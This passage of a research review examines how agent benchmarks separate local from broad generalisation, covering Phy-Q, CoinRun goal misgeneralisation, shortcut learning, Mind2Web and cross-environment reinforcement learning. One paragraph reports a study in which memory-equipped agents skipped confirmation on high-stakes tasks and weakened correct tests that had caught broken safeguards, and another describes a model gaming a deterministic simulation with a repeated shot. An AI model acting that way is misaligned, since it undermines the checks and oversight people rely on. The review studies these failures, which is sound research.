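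Datalab's lead over the symbolic Q-network averaged 6.7 percentage points per scenario, or about 101 points in total over all 15. A lead of 50 points in each of the two direct-shot scenarios would account for nearly all of that total. Xue and colleagues report that the hand-coded agents did better in these two scenarios than in others.

The final version of the Phy-Q score leaves out both direct-shot scenarios. It also borrows an idea from human IQ scores and sets average human performance at 100 and random play at 0. On such a scale, a pass rate P becomes:

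100 × (P − P_random) / (P_human − P_random)

For example, if random play passes 4% of the tasks and people pass 84%, an agent that passes 16% scores 15. Bambirds had the highest agent score, 14. Two of the learners outranked Datalab, which suggests that Datalab's advantage over them came from direct shots. Bambirds stayed ahead of all the learners, so direct shots do not explain the champions' whole lead.

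Much of the rest seems to come from rules that developers wrote into the champions. Datalab and Eagle's Wing have a rule for rolling round objects and had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario. Bambirds analyses the positions of blocks and pigs relative to one another, and it did best in the scenarios about falling objects and clearing paths.

Xue and colleagues note that none of these developers had seen the Phy-Q tasks, and take the result as evidence that rules worked out by people generalise very well. That is a reasonable conclusion about the rules, but it is less convincing as praise for the programs, because the developers did the generalising when they realised, from their own experience of the game, that a round block can roll into a pig. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, a network that discovered the same rule from a few hundred levels would deserve more credit for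 the same score.

The human figure comes from a different procedure. Twenty volunteers played two tasks from each scenario and had up to five attempts at each task, so they could learn from their mistakes. They scored 100% for a task solved on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 20% on the fifth. The Q-networks had only one attempt at each task, so they could not earn partial credit for a later success.

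A stricter procedure would probably lower the human score, but not by enough to close the gap with the agents. A success after the first attempt earned at most 50%, so to average 82.9%, people must have solved at least 66% of the tasks on the first attempt. That is more than three times the best agent's pass rate on the broad test. However, people also have a lifetime of experience with objects that roll and fall, while a Q-network starts with almost none.

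### Whether held-out templates count as broad

Xue and colleagues present Phy-Q's test on templates the agent has never practised as a test of broad generalisation in Chollet's sense. This label is questionable for two reasons.

The category is narrow. An agent trained on bouncing is tested on bouncing, and a learning agent's Phy-Q score is an average over separately trained specialists. No learning agent has to work out whether a level requires a bounce, a roll or a well-timed shot, because all its levels require the same thing. The human players and the hand-coded agents did have to work this out. PHYRE's cross-template test is more demanding in this respect, because the same agent trains on 20 templates and is then tested on five others.

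The test also does not meet Chollet's condition that variation be unforeseeable, because the makers of the learning agents wrote both the training and the test templates. Many of the test templates closely resemble training templates. In the bouncing scenario, for example, one test template differs from its training counterpart mainly in having a bigger pig.

Xue and colleagues used standard networks and the same training settings for every template to discourage tuning, so their knowledge of the test can have given these particular agents little unfair advantage. But anyone who builds an agent today can download all 75 templates and a generator that produces unlimited practice on each, so the test does not stay unfamiliar for long.

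Some of the held-out templates require more than a minor adjustment. In the width scenario, a training template has two openings, and the lower one is wide enough for the bird. In a test template, the upper one is wider. An agent that had learned to aim at the lower opening would fail, while one that had learned to compare the widths would pass. In the height scenario, the agent practises on a level where it has to topple the block on the taller support, then plays one where it needs the block on the shorter support. A local test stays within one template, so it would not reveal that an agent had only learned to aim at the lower opening or to topple the block on the taller support.

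So Phy-Q's second level lies somewhere between local and broad generalisation. It goes beyond a local test by checking whether an agent can apply a practised rule in a layout it has not practised. But the rule is guaranteed to have occurred in training, which makes a failure informative but also removes much of the surprise that Chollet had in mind. The test is therefore better at showing that an agent lacks broad generalisation than at showing that it has it. An agent that cannot transfer one rule to a similar layout is unlikely to cope with a stranger's kitchen, but it may fail there even if it can make that transfer.

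### Later tests of physical reasoning

*NovPhy* (2023), a testbed by several of the same researchers, restores some of the surprise by introducing novelties into five of the Angry Birds scenarios (single force, multiple forces, rolling, falling and sliding). The agent has to detect that something has changed and then adapt. This is closer to Chollet's proposal that an arbiter should alter a game after the agent has trained on it, although the novelties are again a surprise only if developers don't know them beforehand.

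*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models, which process both images and text, on six sets of physics puzzles, including PHYRE and Angry Birds. The models received no training on the puzzles, so PHYRE's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar templates no longer applied, and *DeepPHY* merged the two test sets. A model may have learned a great deal about such puzzles before the test, but the split can't be used to find out what.

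Xu and colleagues simplified PHYRE so that a model only had to choose one of 25 positions and one of five sizes for the ball. Even so, the models generally solved less than 4% of the tasks on the first attempt, and the best reached 23.1% with ten attempts. On 34 Angry Birds levels, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 14, while a human player passed 22 and random play passed six. These pass rates can't be compared with Phy-Q's because the levels were different.

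In the same set of tests, one high score in a billiards simulation was little evidence of skill. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time, apparently matching the human player, by repeating a full-power shot that happened to work. The shot kept working because the simulation always started and played out in the same way. None of the models made real use of spin to control the ball.

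All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best models of 2026 would do better on PHYRE than those of 2025.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on one physical task helps a vision-language model with another. Earlier work had found that models trained on worked examples improved at simple physical tasks without learning rules that worked in new contexts. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspected that the models needed to act and observe the consequences, as the Q-networks do, so they trained models by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment. The models improved at the task they practised but, whether or not they had learned by interacting, did not reliably generalise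 to related tasks, even when the tasks looked similar and relied on the same physical principles. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in a very different kind of learner, which makes it less likely that their result in Angry Birds was due only to small networks and short training.

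## How a memorised heuristic passes a local test

Xue and colleagues suspected that Phy-Q's learning agents scored better on local tests because they had memorised heuristics. Such heuristics can produce a high score on a local test because its levels share the regularities that made the heuristics work in training.

### A cue that earns as much as the rule

A program that generates levels from one template varies some details and keeps others fixed. An agent that practises on many of these levels meets the varying details in many combinations and can learn to cope with them, but it can't learn from practice which of the fixed details matter. Suppose one fixed detail, the cue, accompanies success in every level. Acting on the cue then earns the same reward as acting on the rule, so an algorithm that learns only from reward has no basis for selecting the rule over the cue. An agent that acts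 on the cue also scores as well on the local test as one that acts on the rule, because the test levels come from the same program and have the same fixed details.

An invented example based on Phy-Q's width scenario shows the effect. To reach a pig, a bird has to fly through the wider of two openings in a wall. In the practised template, the wider opening is always at the bottom, but the size of the openings and the position of the wall vary. One agent learns the cue and aims at the lower opening, while another learns the rule and aims at the wider one. Each agent hits its chosen opening 90% of the time, and the bird never fits through the narrower one. The broad test has 20 levels from each of three new templates, only one of which has the wider opening at the bottom.

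| Invented agent | Practice (80 levels) | Local test (20 levels) | Broad test (60 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the lower opening | 72 passed | 18 passed | 18 passed |
| Aims at the wider opening | 72 passed | 18 passed | 54 passed |

A longer local test would not separate the agents, because each would pass about 1,800 of 2,000 levels. The broad test does separate them, but the agent that aims low still passes 30% of it, all on levels from the template where the cue happens to agree with the rule. A middling broad score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has partly learned the rule.

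Reliance on a cue is hard to detect even when the cue is imperfect. Suppose the wider opening is at the top in four of the 80 practice levels. Aiming low then passes about 68 practice levels instead of 72, so following the rule earns slightly more reward. But a local test of 20 levels would contain only one exception on average, and the two agents' expected scores would differ by less than one level.

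Researchers call this pattern shortcut learning (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). When a cue and a rule earn the same reward, what the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues expect this to be the cue in many cases, because cues often involve simpler features or appear more often than the reward. In one of their maze experiments, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

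### CoinRun and the moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, one of the games that Chollet classes as local tests. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach its only reward, a coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. All the agents had the same amount of playing time. The table gives the percentage of levels they solved, averaged over five repeats, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for a deeper one.

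| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks did about 33 percentage points worse on new levels than on practised ones, so much of what they had learned was specific to those 100 levels. With 16,000, the gap was less than two points. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in some games in Procgen, a later suite, the gap is small only because the agents do badly on both sets of levels. CoinRun scores were high, so this does not explain the small gap there.

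But training on more levels only helps with details that differ between levels, and the coin was at the far right in all of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

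Every training level also ended in a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The part of the network that estimates future reward had instead learned to respond to the wall. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

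An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the 59.1% may not indicate partial success. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

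Sometimes it is unclear which feature is the cue and which is the rule. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes fit "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" equally well, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers meant the first.

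### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in a field where the rule is beyond doubt. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. This was a local test because the same simulator produced the new systems.

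For a test further from training, Vafa and colleagues gave the network additional training on examples of gravitational force and asked it to predict the force in other cases. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The examples included two force values from each test system, so the masses were fixed and only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance.

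The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple method that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and velocities, so neither the amount of data nor the search for a formula explains the network's failure. However, this method started with the quantities that appear in the law, whereas the network had to infer them from a list of coordinates.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the way the coordinates were encoded was part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. They trained new networks on coordinates given as plain numbers, added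 noise to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

A network that could use 100 past positions represented the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well, while a network that could use only two did the reverse. The first network predicted future positions better. It fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton explained them. This method is hardly a crude shortcut, but it doesn't directly give the force.

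Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of the failure, but they did not repeat the test in which a network has to use its information on a new task. They instead measured what information the networks contained, and they used a simpler version of the orbit data.

### Heuristics in language-model agents

A common way to train a language-model agent is to record a stronger model completing tasks and train the agent to imitate the recordings. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments to test what such agents learn. The tasks stayed the same, and the instructions still described what each action did. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained agent AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. In one version of the shop, "click" became "press", and a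 trained agent kept issuing "click" commands even though the environment listed the valid actions.

The new names mostly had little effect on models without this training, which suggests that renaming did not make the tasks much harder. GPT-3.5 improved in WebShop. But GPT-5-mini fell there from 36.2 to 34.2 with synonyms and to 1.3 with meaningless symbols, so the results with synonyms are better evidence of a shortcut.

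Gu and colleagues also tested several models before and after training, and the results varied widely. Training raised Qwen3-8B's WebShop score from 10.8 to 86.4, and the model kept most of that gain after renaming, scoring at least 80 with either set of new names. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, training raised Gemma3-4B's score from 7.5 to 30.5, but nearly all of that gain depended on the original names. The score fell to 10.5 with synonyms and 4.5 with symbols.

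Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts, can also produce shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. They attached an irrelevant tag to the factual questions, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. When they then gave the model simple maths problems, it searched the web on 0.9% of them without that label and 40.1% with it. A test that checked only the answers would have missed this shortcut, because the model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. Its accuracy was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it.

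The shortcut formed only for web search, which the model had learned to use well. When Yang and colleagues attached coding tags to the maths problems instead, the model did not start running code on factual questions, but it had also made little progress in maths during training. They suggest that an agent may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact percentages could be partly due to chance.

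These trained models were small, but large models can fail similarly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models that could keep notes between sessions, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of Claude. When users asked an agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, it later skipped confirmation in simulated high-stakes tasks too. The shortcut came from the agent's notes rather than its training, and sessions without memory served as the control. Notes from a legitimate job, repairing outdated software tests, also led agents to weaken correct tests that had caught broken safeguards.

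However, strong agents do not depend on every surface detail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that cosmetic changes to the computer environment lowered a Claude agent's success rate only from 70.2% to 67.5%, and a GPT-5 agent's from 57.6% to 56.1%. The changes affected consistency more. The share of tasks that the Claude agent completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

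### Other reasons for a low broad score

A large difference between local and broad scores does not by itself show that an agent relies on a memorised heuristic. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop. The model's score rose 57.9 points there but only 4.8 on average in four other environments. The agent may have learned shortcuts specific to the shop, but the other environments, which included a household and a crafting game, had different actions and required different background knowledge, so even a thorough understanding of online shopping might not have helped much.

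Testers can check whether the broad test is simply harder by giving both tests to players that have not practised on either. If these players also score lower on the broad test, difficulty explains at least part of the drop. The hand-coded agents in Phy-Q provided this comparison, as did the models that Gu and colleagues tested without extra training. Testers can also train an agent directly on the tasks in the broad test. If it still does badly, the tasks may be too hard for that type of agent.

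The best check for a heuristic is to change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same. Moving the coin did this fairly well, and adding a label to a maths problem did it almost perfectly. The kind of mistake is also informative. An agent with no useful skills would fail in many different ways, whereas one that follows a cue should make the specific mistake that the cue leads to, such as running past the coin or issuing a "click" command that no longer exists.

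An agent may also have learned the rule but fail to apply it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure, in which agents often did not use information they came across during a task. The researchers planted complete solutions in the environments of several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents discovered the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of those cases. On AppWorld, in over 90% of attempts, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Some agents might have avoided the planted solutions because using them looked like cheating.

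A hint can show whether an agent knows a rule but is not applying it. In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. The models mostly predicted these poorly, although their training text contained plenty of physics. If they did well once they were told that the values were forces, their problem would have been failing to recognise that the law of gravitation applied.

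If an agent can't understand a hint, testers can give it a little practice on the new task and compare its result with that of an identical agent that starts from scratch. Vafa and colleagues did this with networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The new task was to judge which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training, so it had learned something about the board that was useful beyond predicting moves. Xue and colleagues' results include no such comparison. Their agents may have learned nothing general about bouncing, or they may have learned something they could have applied after a few practice levels on a new template.

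### In defence of local tests

A local test is the right test when an agent will only do what it practised. Chollet, for example, accepts skill as the measure for a machine whose only purpose is to play chess. If the coin is always at the far right, running right is a good strategy, and checking for the coin is unnecessary. A method with a narrower use can even be better within its range, as the network that fitted ellipses was at predicting orbits. The risk is that conditions change after the test. An agent that has learned to "click" works until somebody redesigns the shop, and its local score doesn't show that it will then fail.

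Another reply is that more varied training can remove shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. Xi and colleagues found that training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results than training on one.

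How much variety an agent needs differs from case to case. In a maze where the goal was always in a region near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large. In the experiment with irrelevant tags, the shortcut was still clear when 20% of the tagged questions were maths problems but disappeared when 30% were. Extra training does not always help at first. As Gu and colleagues trained a model on database tasks, its score with the original action names rose while its score with new names fell and recovered only later.

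Training also has to vary the feature that the shortcut relies on. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in many ways, but not in the position of the coin. Someone had to suspect that the position mattered before they could vary it. Varied training therefore works well against shortcuts that developers can foresee, but Chollet's definition of broad generalisation includes situations they did not foresee.

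A more radical reply is that a large enough collection of heuristics may be all an agent needs. Vafa and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of Othello and one of mathematics, which found that networks used "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game or the arithmetic. Their own Othello networks fit this description. When they trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned just enough about the board to find legal moves. The top choices of all five types of network were legal more than 99% of the time.

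Chollet defines broad generalisation by the range of tasks a system can handle, not by how it handles them. A collection of heuristics that copes with a wide category of tasks, including unforeseen ones, meets the definition as well as a single rule would. However, a rule such as Newton's gives some indication of where it should hold, whereas a tester has to find the gaps in a set of heuristics by trying tasks outside the training distribution.

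## Two-level tests for agents that use websites and software

Phy-Q and PHYRE hold out templates, but real websites do not come from a template generator, so tests of language-model agents have to hold out something else, such as tasks, websites, applications, sets of tools or whole domains.

### Mind2Web's three splits

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites that are popular in the United States. Crowd workers proposed the tasks and recorded the actions that completed them, an average of 7.3 per task. The websites belong to five categories, called domains: travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service. An agent receives a request and a saved copy of each web page, and has to choose what to click, select or type.

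Agents train on 1,009 of the tasks, and the rest form three test sets. In the cross-task test, the agent has trained on the same websites and probably on similar requests. In the cross-website test, the websites are new but belong to categories the agent has trained on. In the cross-domain test, every website belongs to the information or service category, neither of which appears in training. The table gives the results for the agent that got the most steps right, which used a fine-tuned version of the language model Flan-T5.

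| Test | What is new | Tasks | Steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The request | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | The website | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | The category of website | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

A step is correct if the agent picks the right element on the page and performs the right action on it. Deng and colleagues scored each step as if the agent had done all the earlier ones correctly, but they counted a task as complete only if every step was right. This is why the two columns differ so much. An agent with an independent 52% chance of getting each of seven steps right would complete only about 1% of its tasks. Because so few tasks were completed, the step scores are the better guide to generalisation.

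The trained agent's step score fell by about 13 percentage points on new websites, and some of that drop may be because those websites were harder. GPT-4, which had not been trained on Mind2Web and received only three worked examples, got 36.2% of steps right in the cross-task test, 30.1% in the cross-website test and 26.4% in the cross-domain test, on samples of 50 tasks per test. GPT-3.5, under the same conditions, scored 17.4%, 16.2% and 18.6%, which suggests that the new websites were not harder, but it did badly on all three tests, partly because it tended to reject all the options it was offered.

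More surprisingly, the agent did no worse on new categories of website than on new websites in familiar categories. Deng and colleagues think the main obstacle was the variety of page designs and controls. Tasks in different categories often share the same operations, and a language model may already know in general terms how to break a request into steps. Finding the right button on an unfamiliar page is harder, whether the page belongs to a shop or a government office. The amount a designer holds out is therefore a poor measure of how far a test is from the training data. In Chollet's terms, a solution for a new category may contain little more new information than a solution for a new website in a familiar one.

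The cross-task score may also be too high, even for a local test. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that the cross-task test overlaps substantially with the training tasks. To reduce this overlap, it pooled the two sets, measured how similar each task was to the others on the same website, and made a new test set from the least similar ones.

### Where web agents stand now

Mind2Web's scores are now out of date. They were also somewhat too low, because its saved pages could not respond to actions that nobody had recorded. An agent could therefore fail by taking a different but valid route. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, and found that most agents completed only about 30% of its tasks.

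Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard now lists scores of 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 97.0% for Browser Use's agent. Different automatic judges scored the two agents, so the results do not show which is better. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (December 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on live websites raised the score of its largest model, which anyone can download, from 64.8% to 75.3%.

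Agents that operate desktop software have also improved. Dong (2026) reports in *OSWorld-Pro* that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, a standard test of such agents. The same model scored 75.7% on Dong's own test, which divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checks progress through them.

These results show that agents can now complete most of the test tasks. Online-Mind2Web doesn't measure how much an agent's performance drops on an unfamiliar site, because it is a single set of 300 tasks, without separate tests for new requests, websites and categories. *WebGym* (2026) keeps part of that distinction, since its test set contains only websites that never appear in training. It provides nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites for reinforcement learning.

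### Matching the test to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that the more general a benchmark's agents are meant to be, the more its held-out test set should differ from the training set. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality and checks whether 17 agent benchmarks held out what their level requires.

| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
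|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under unchanging conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in different domains | Domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues also gave credit for planning a suitable test set. Seven had neither a held-out set nor a stated plan for one. The counts depend partly on judgement, because many designers had not made clear how general their agents were meant to be, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess.

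Mind2Web was the only domain-general benchmark that passed, because it holds out the information and service categories. Kapoor and colleagues define "domain" more broadly than Deng and colleagues do, and count all web browsing as one domain. Under this broader definition, Mind2Web's cross-domain test tests new tasks within a single domain.

Their main example of what can go wrong is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses and would be useless on most other sites.

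STeP's developers aimed to build reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, so Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse them of cheating. But someone choosing an agent for general web use could easily misread its WebArena score. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, the developers had done much of the generalising themselves, and WebArena had no held-out tasks that could have revealed this. Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of overfitting a more serious problem for agent benchmarks than contamination, because a developer can program the answers to a few hundred tasks into an agent.

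They make benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing them off once is easier than checking every agent for them. They also recommend keeping the test set secret. This is sound advice for a new benchmark, but it requires designers to decide at the start what their scores should measure.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Researchers can also hold out an entire environment, with its own goals, observations and actions. Xi and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Training raised a model's score in its training environment by 15 to 79 points. In the other four, the average gain was 3.3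 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.4 for one with 7 billion.

Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When the larger model practised only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by practising on the hard tasks themselves. The model had therefore learned to do more than repeat the tasks it had practised, even though its gains in other environments were small.

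The averages also hide large differences between pairs of environments. Practice in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Both environments require an agent to write a good search query and pick out what matters from the results. Practice in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list.

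Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* and mostly found losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated laboratory called SciWorld. The table gives success rates from one set of runs, with the score in the practised environment in italics.

| Practised in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
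|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

The model gained 36 points on average in environments where it practised and lost about four in the others, where all 12 scores fell. Results differ between studies even for the same pair of environments. Practice in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by almost six points but lowered this model's by almost eight.

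The difference in models may be part of the explanation. Preparation also differed. The model in the table had already been trained on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld before reinforcement learning began. Only Sokoban was new to it, so most of the losses in the table involve forgetting. But forgetting is not inevitable. When Xi and colleagues trained a model fully in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

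### What helps transfer

In the study by Liu and colleagues, practice in SciWorld and Sokoban did the least damage to other skills, and practice in ALFWorld did the most. To explain this order, they point to the amount of text the agent has to read at each step, which is larger in SciWorld and Sokoban than in ALFWorld, and the number of steps it needs, which is larger in those two than in WebShop. Realism does not explain the order, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a home. They call the evidence for the two properties indicative, and with only four environments, many other properties could fit the same order.

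They then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant details, such as a remark that the wall was blue, to half of the practice attempts. After practising in WebShop with these distractions, the model scored 25.8 in ALFWorld, above its starting point, compared with 17.0 without them. Its scores in Sokoban and SciWorld also rose, though less. The distractions helped less when the model practised in ALFWorld or Sokoban. They may work by making it harder for the agent to rely on the exact form of a familiar screen.

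Reasoning step by step before each action also helped in most cases. In runs without the preparatory examples, practice in ALFWorld raised the score there by 47.2 points with reasoning and 51.2 without it, so the agent that did not reason would look better on a local test. But in WebShop, that agent completed 0.8% of the tasks, while the agent that reasoned completed 15.2%. In Sokoban, however, a model that had practised in WebShop without reasoning did better than one that reasoned.

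Another approach is to train agents in many environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) used programs to create artificial environments for reinforcement learning. Training in ten of them made an agent much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfitted. Training in 100 made it better, and training in 526 improved it further. *Agent-World* (2026), a separate project, increased the number of training environments from zero to almost 2,000. The average score on four outside tests, which included database work and airline customer service, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

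Adding more tasks does not fully substitute for adding more kinds of environment. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models, varying the number of tasks, tools and databases separately. As training data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks. This fits the CoinRun result, where 100,000 levels were not varied enough because the coin's position never changed.

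### One agent in many environments

A developer can get high scores on several benchmarks by building a different agent for each. To show that a single agent is general, a tester has to run it unmodified on all of them. Kapoor and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether this needed a special benchmark or whether testers could combine results from domain-general ones. Combining results can work, but only if the same agent produced them all.

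The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) comes close to such a test. According to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it uses common evaluation software for nine benchmarks in web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. But the agents vary more than the procedure used to test them. For Online-Mind2Web, the leaderboard combined 12 language models with two harnesses built for web tasks, SeeAct and Browser-Use. A harness is the software that gives a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, completed 42.3% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% with Browser-Use and 36.7% with SeeAct.

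A model that does well across this leaderboard may therefore do so partly because people adapted the harness to each domain. The leaderboard also lacks the newest models because, according to Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* page, its maintainers have stopped adding them while they work on measuring reliability.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built *OmniaBench*, a newer benchmark for general agents with working environments for a wide range of applications. They found that frontier models specialised in different domains. An average over many environments can hide this unevenness. Two agents could both average 60%, one by scoring 60% everywhere and the other by scoring 90% in half the environments and 30% in the rest. The second would be a poor choice for someone who does not know what work will come up.

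### Amazon, eBay and the border between the levels

Mind2Web's cross-task test is local, because the agent has practised on the same websites. Moving from a shop to a laboratory is much closer to broad generalisation, because the goals and the available actions change. It may go further than Chollet's definition requires, since his examples of broad generalisation stay within one domain.

New websites fall between the two levels, and researchers classify them differently. Liu and colleagues use "in-domain" for an agent that has practised shopping on Amazon and then shops on eBay, and reserve "cross-domain" for changes as large as going from shopping to mathematics. Deng and colleagues treat any website absent from training as outside the training distribution. Kapoor and colleagues accept a move from a simulated shop to Amazon as a suitable test for a task-specific agent, but also give new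 websites as an example of what a domain-general benchmark should hold out.

Whether a test on a new website is local or broad depends partly on the request. To buy a new phone charger for under $15, an agent can follow the same plan on Amazon and on a site that also runs auctions: search, filter by price, compare and pay. Only the layout differs, so the test is close to local. To win a used camera in an auction that ends tonight, the agent has to decide how much to bid and when, and ordinary purchases on Amazon give it no practice at that. A cross-website test could include both requests and report a single score.

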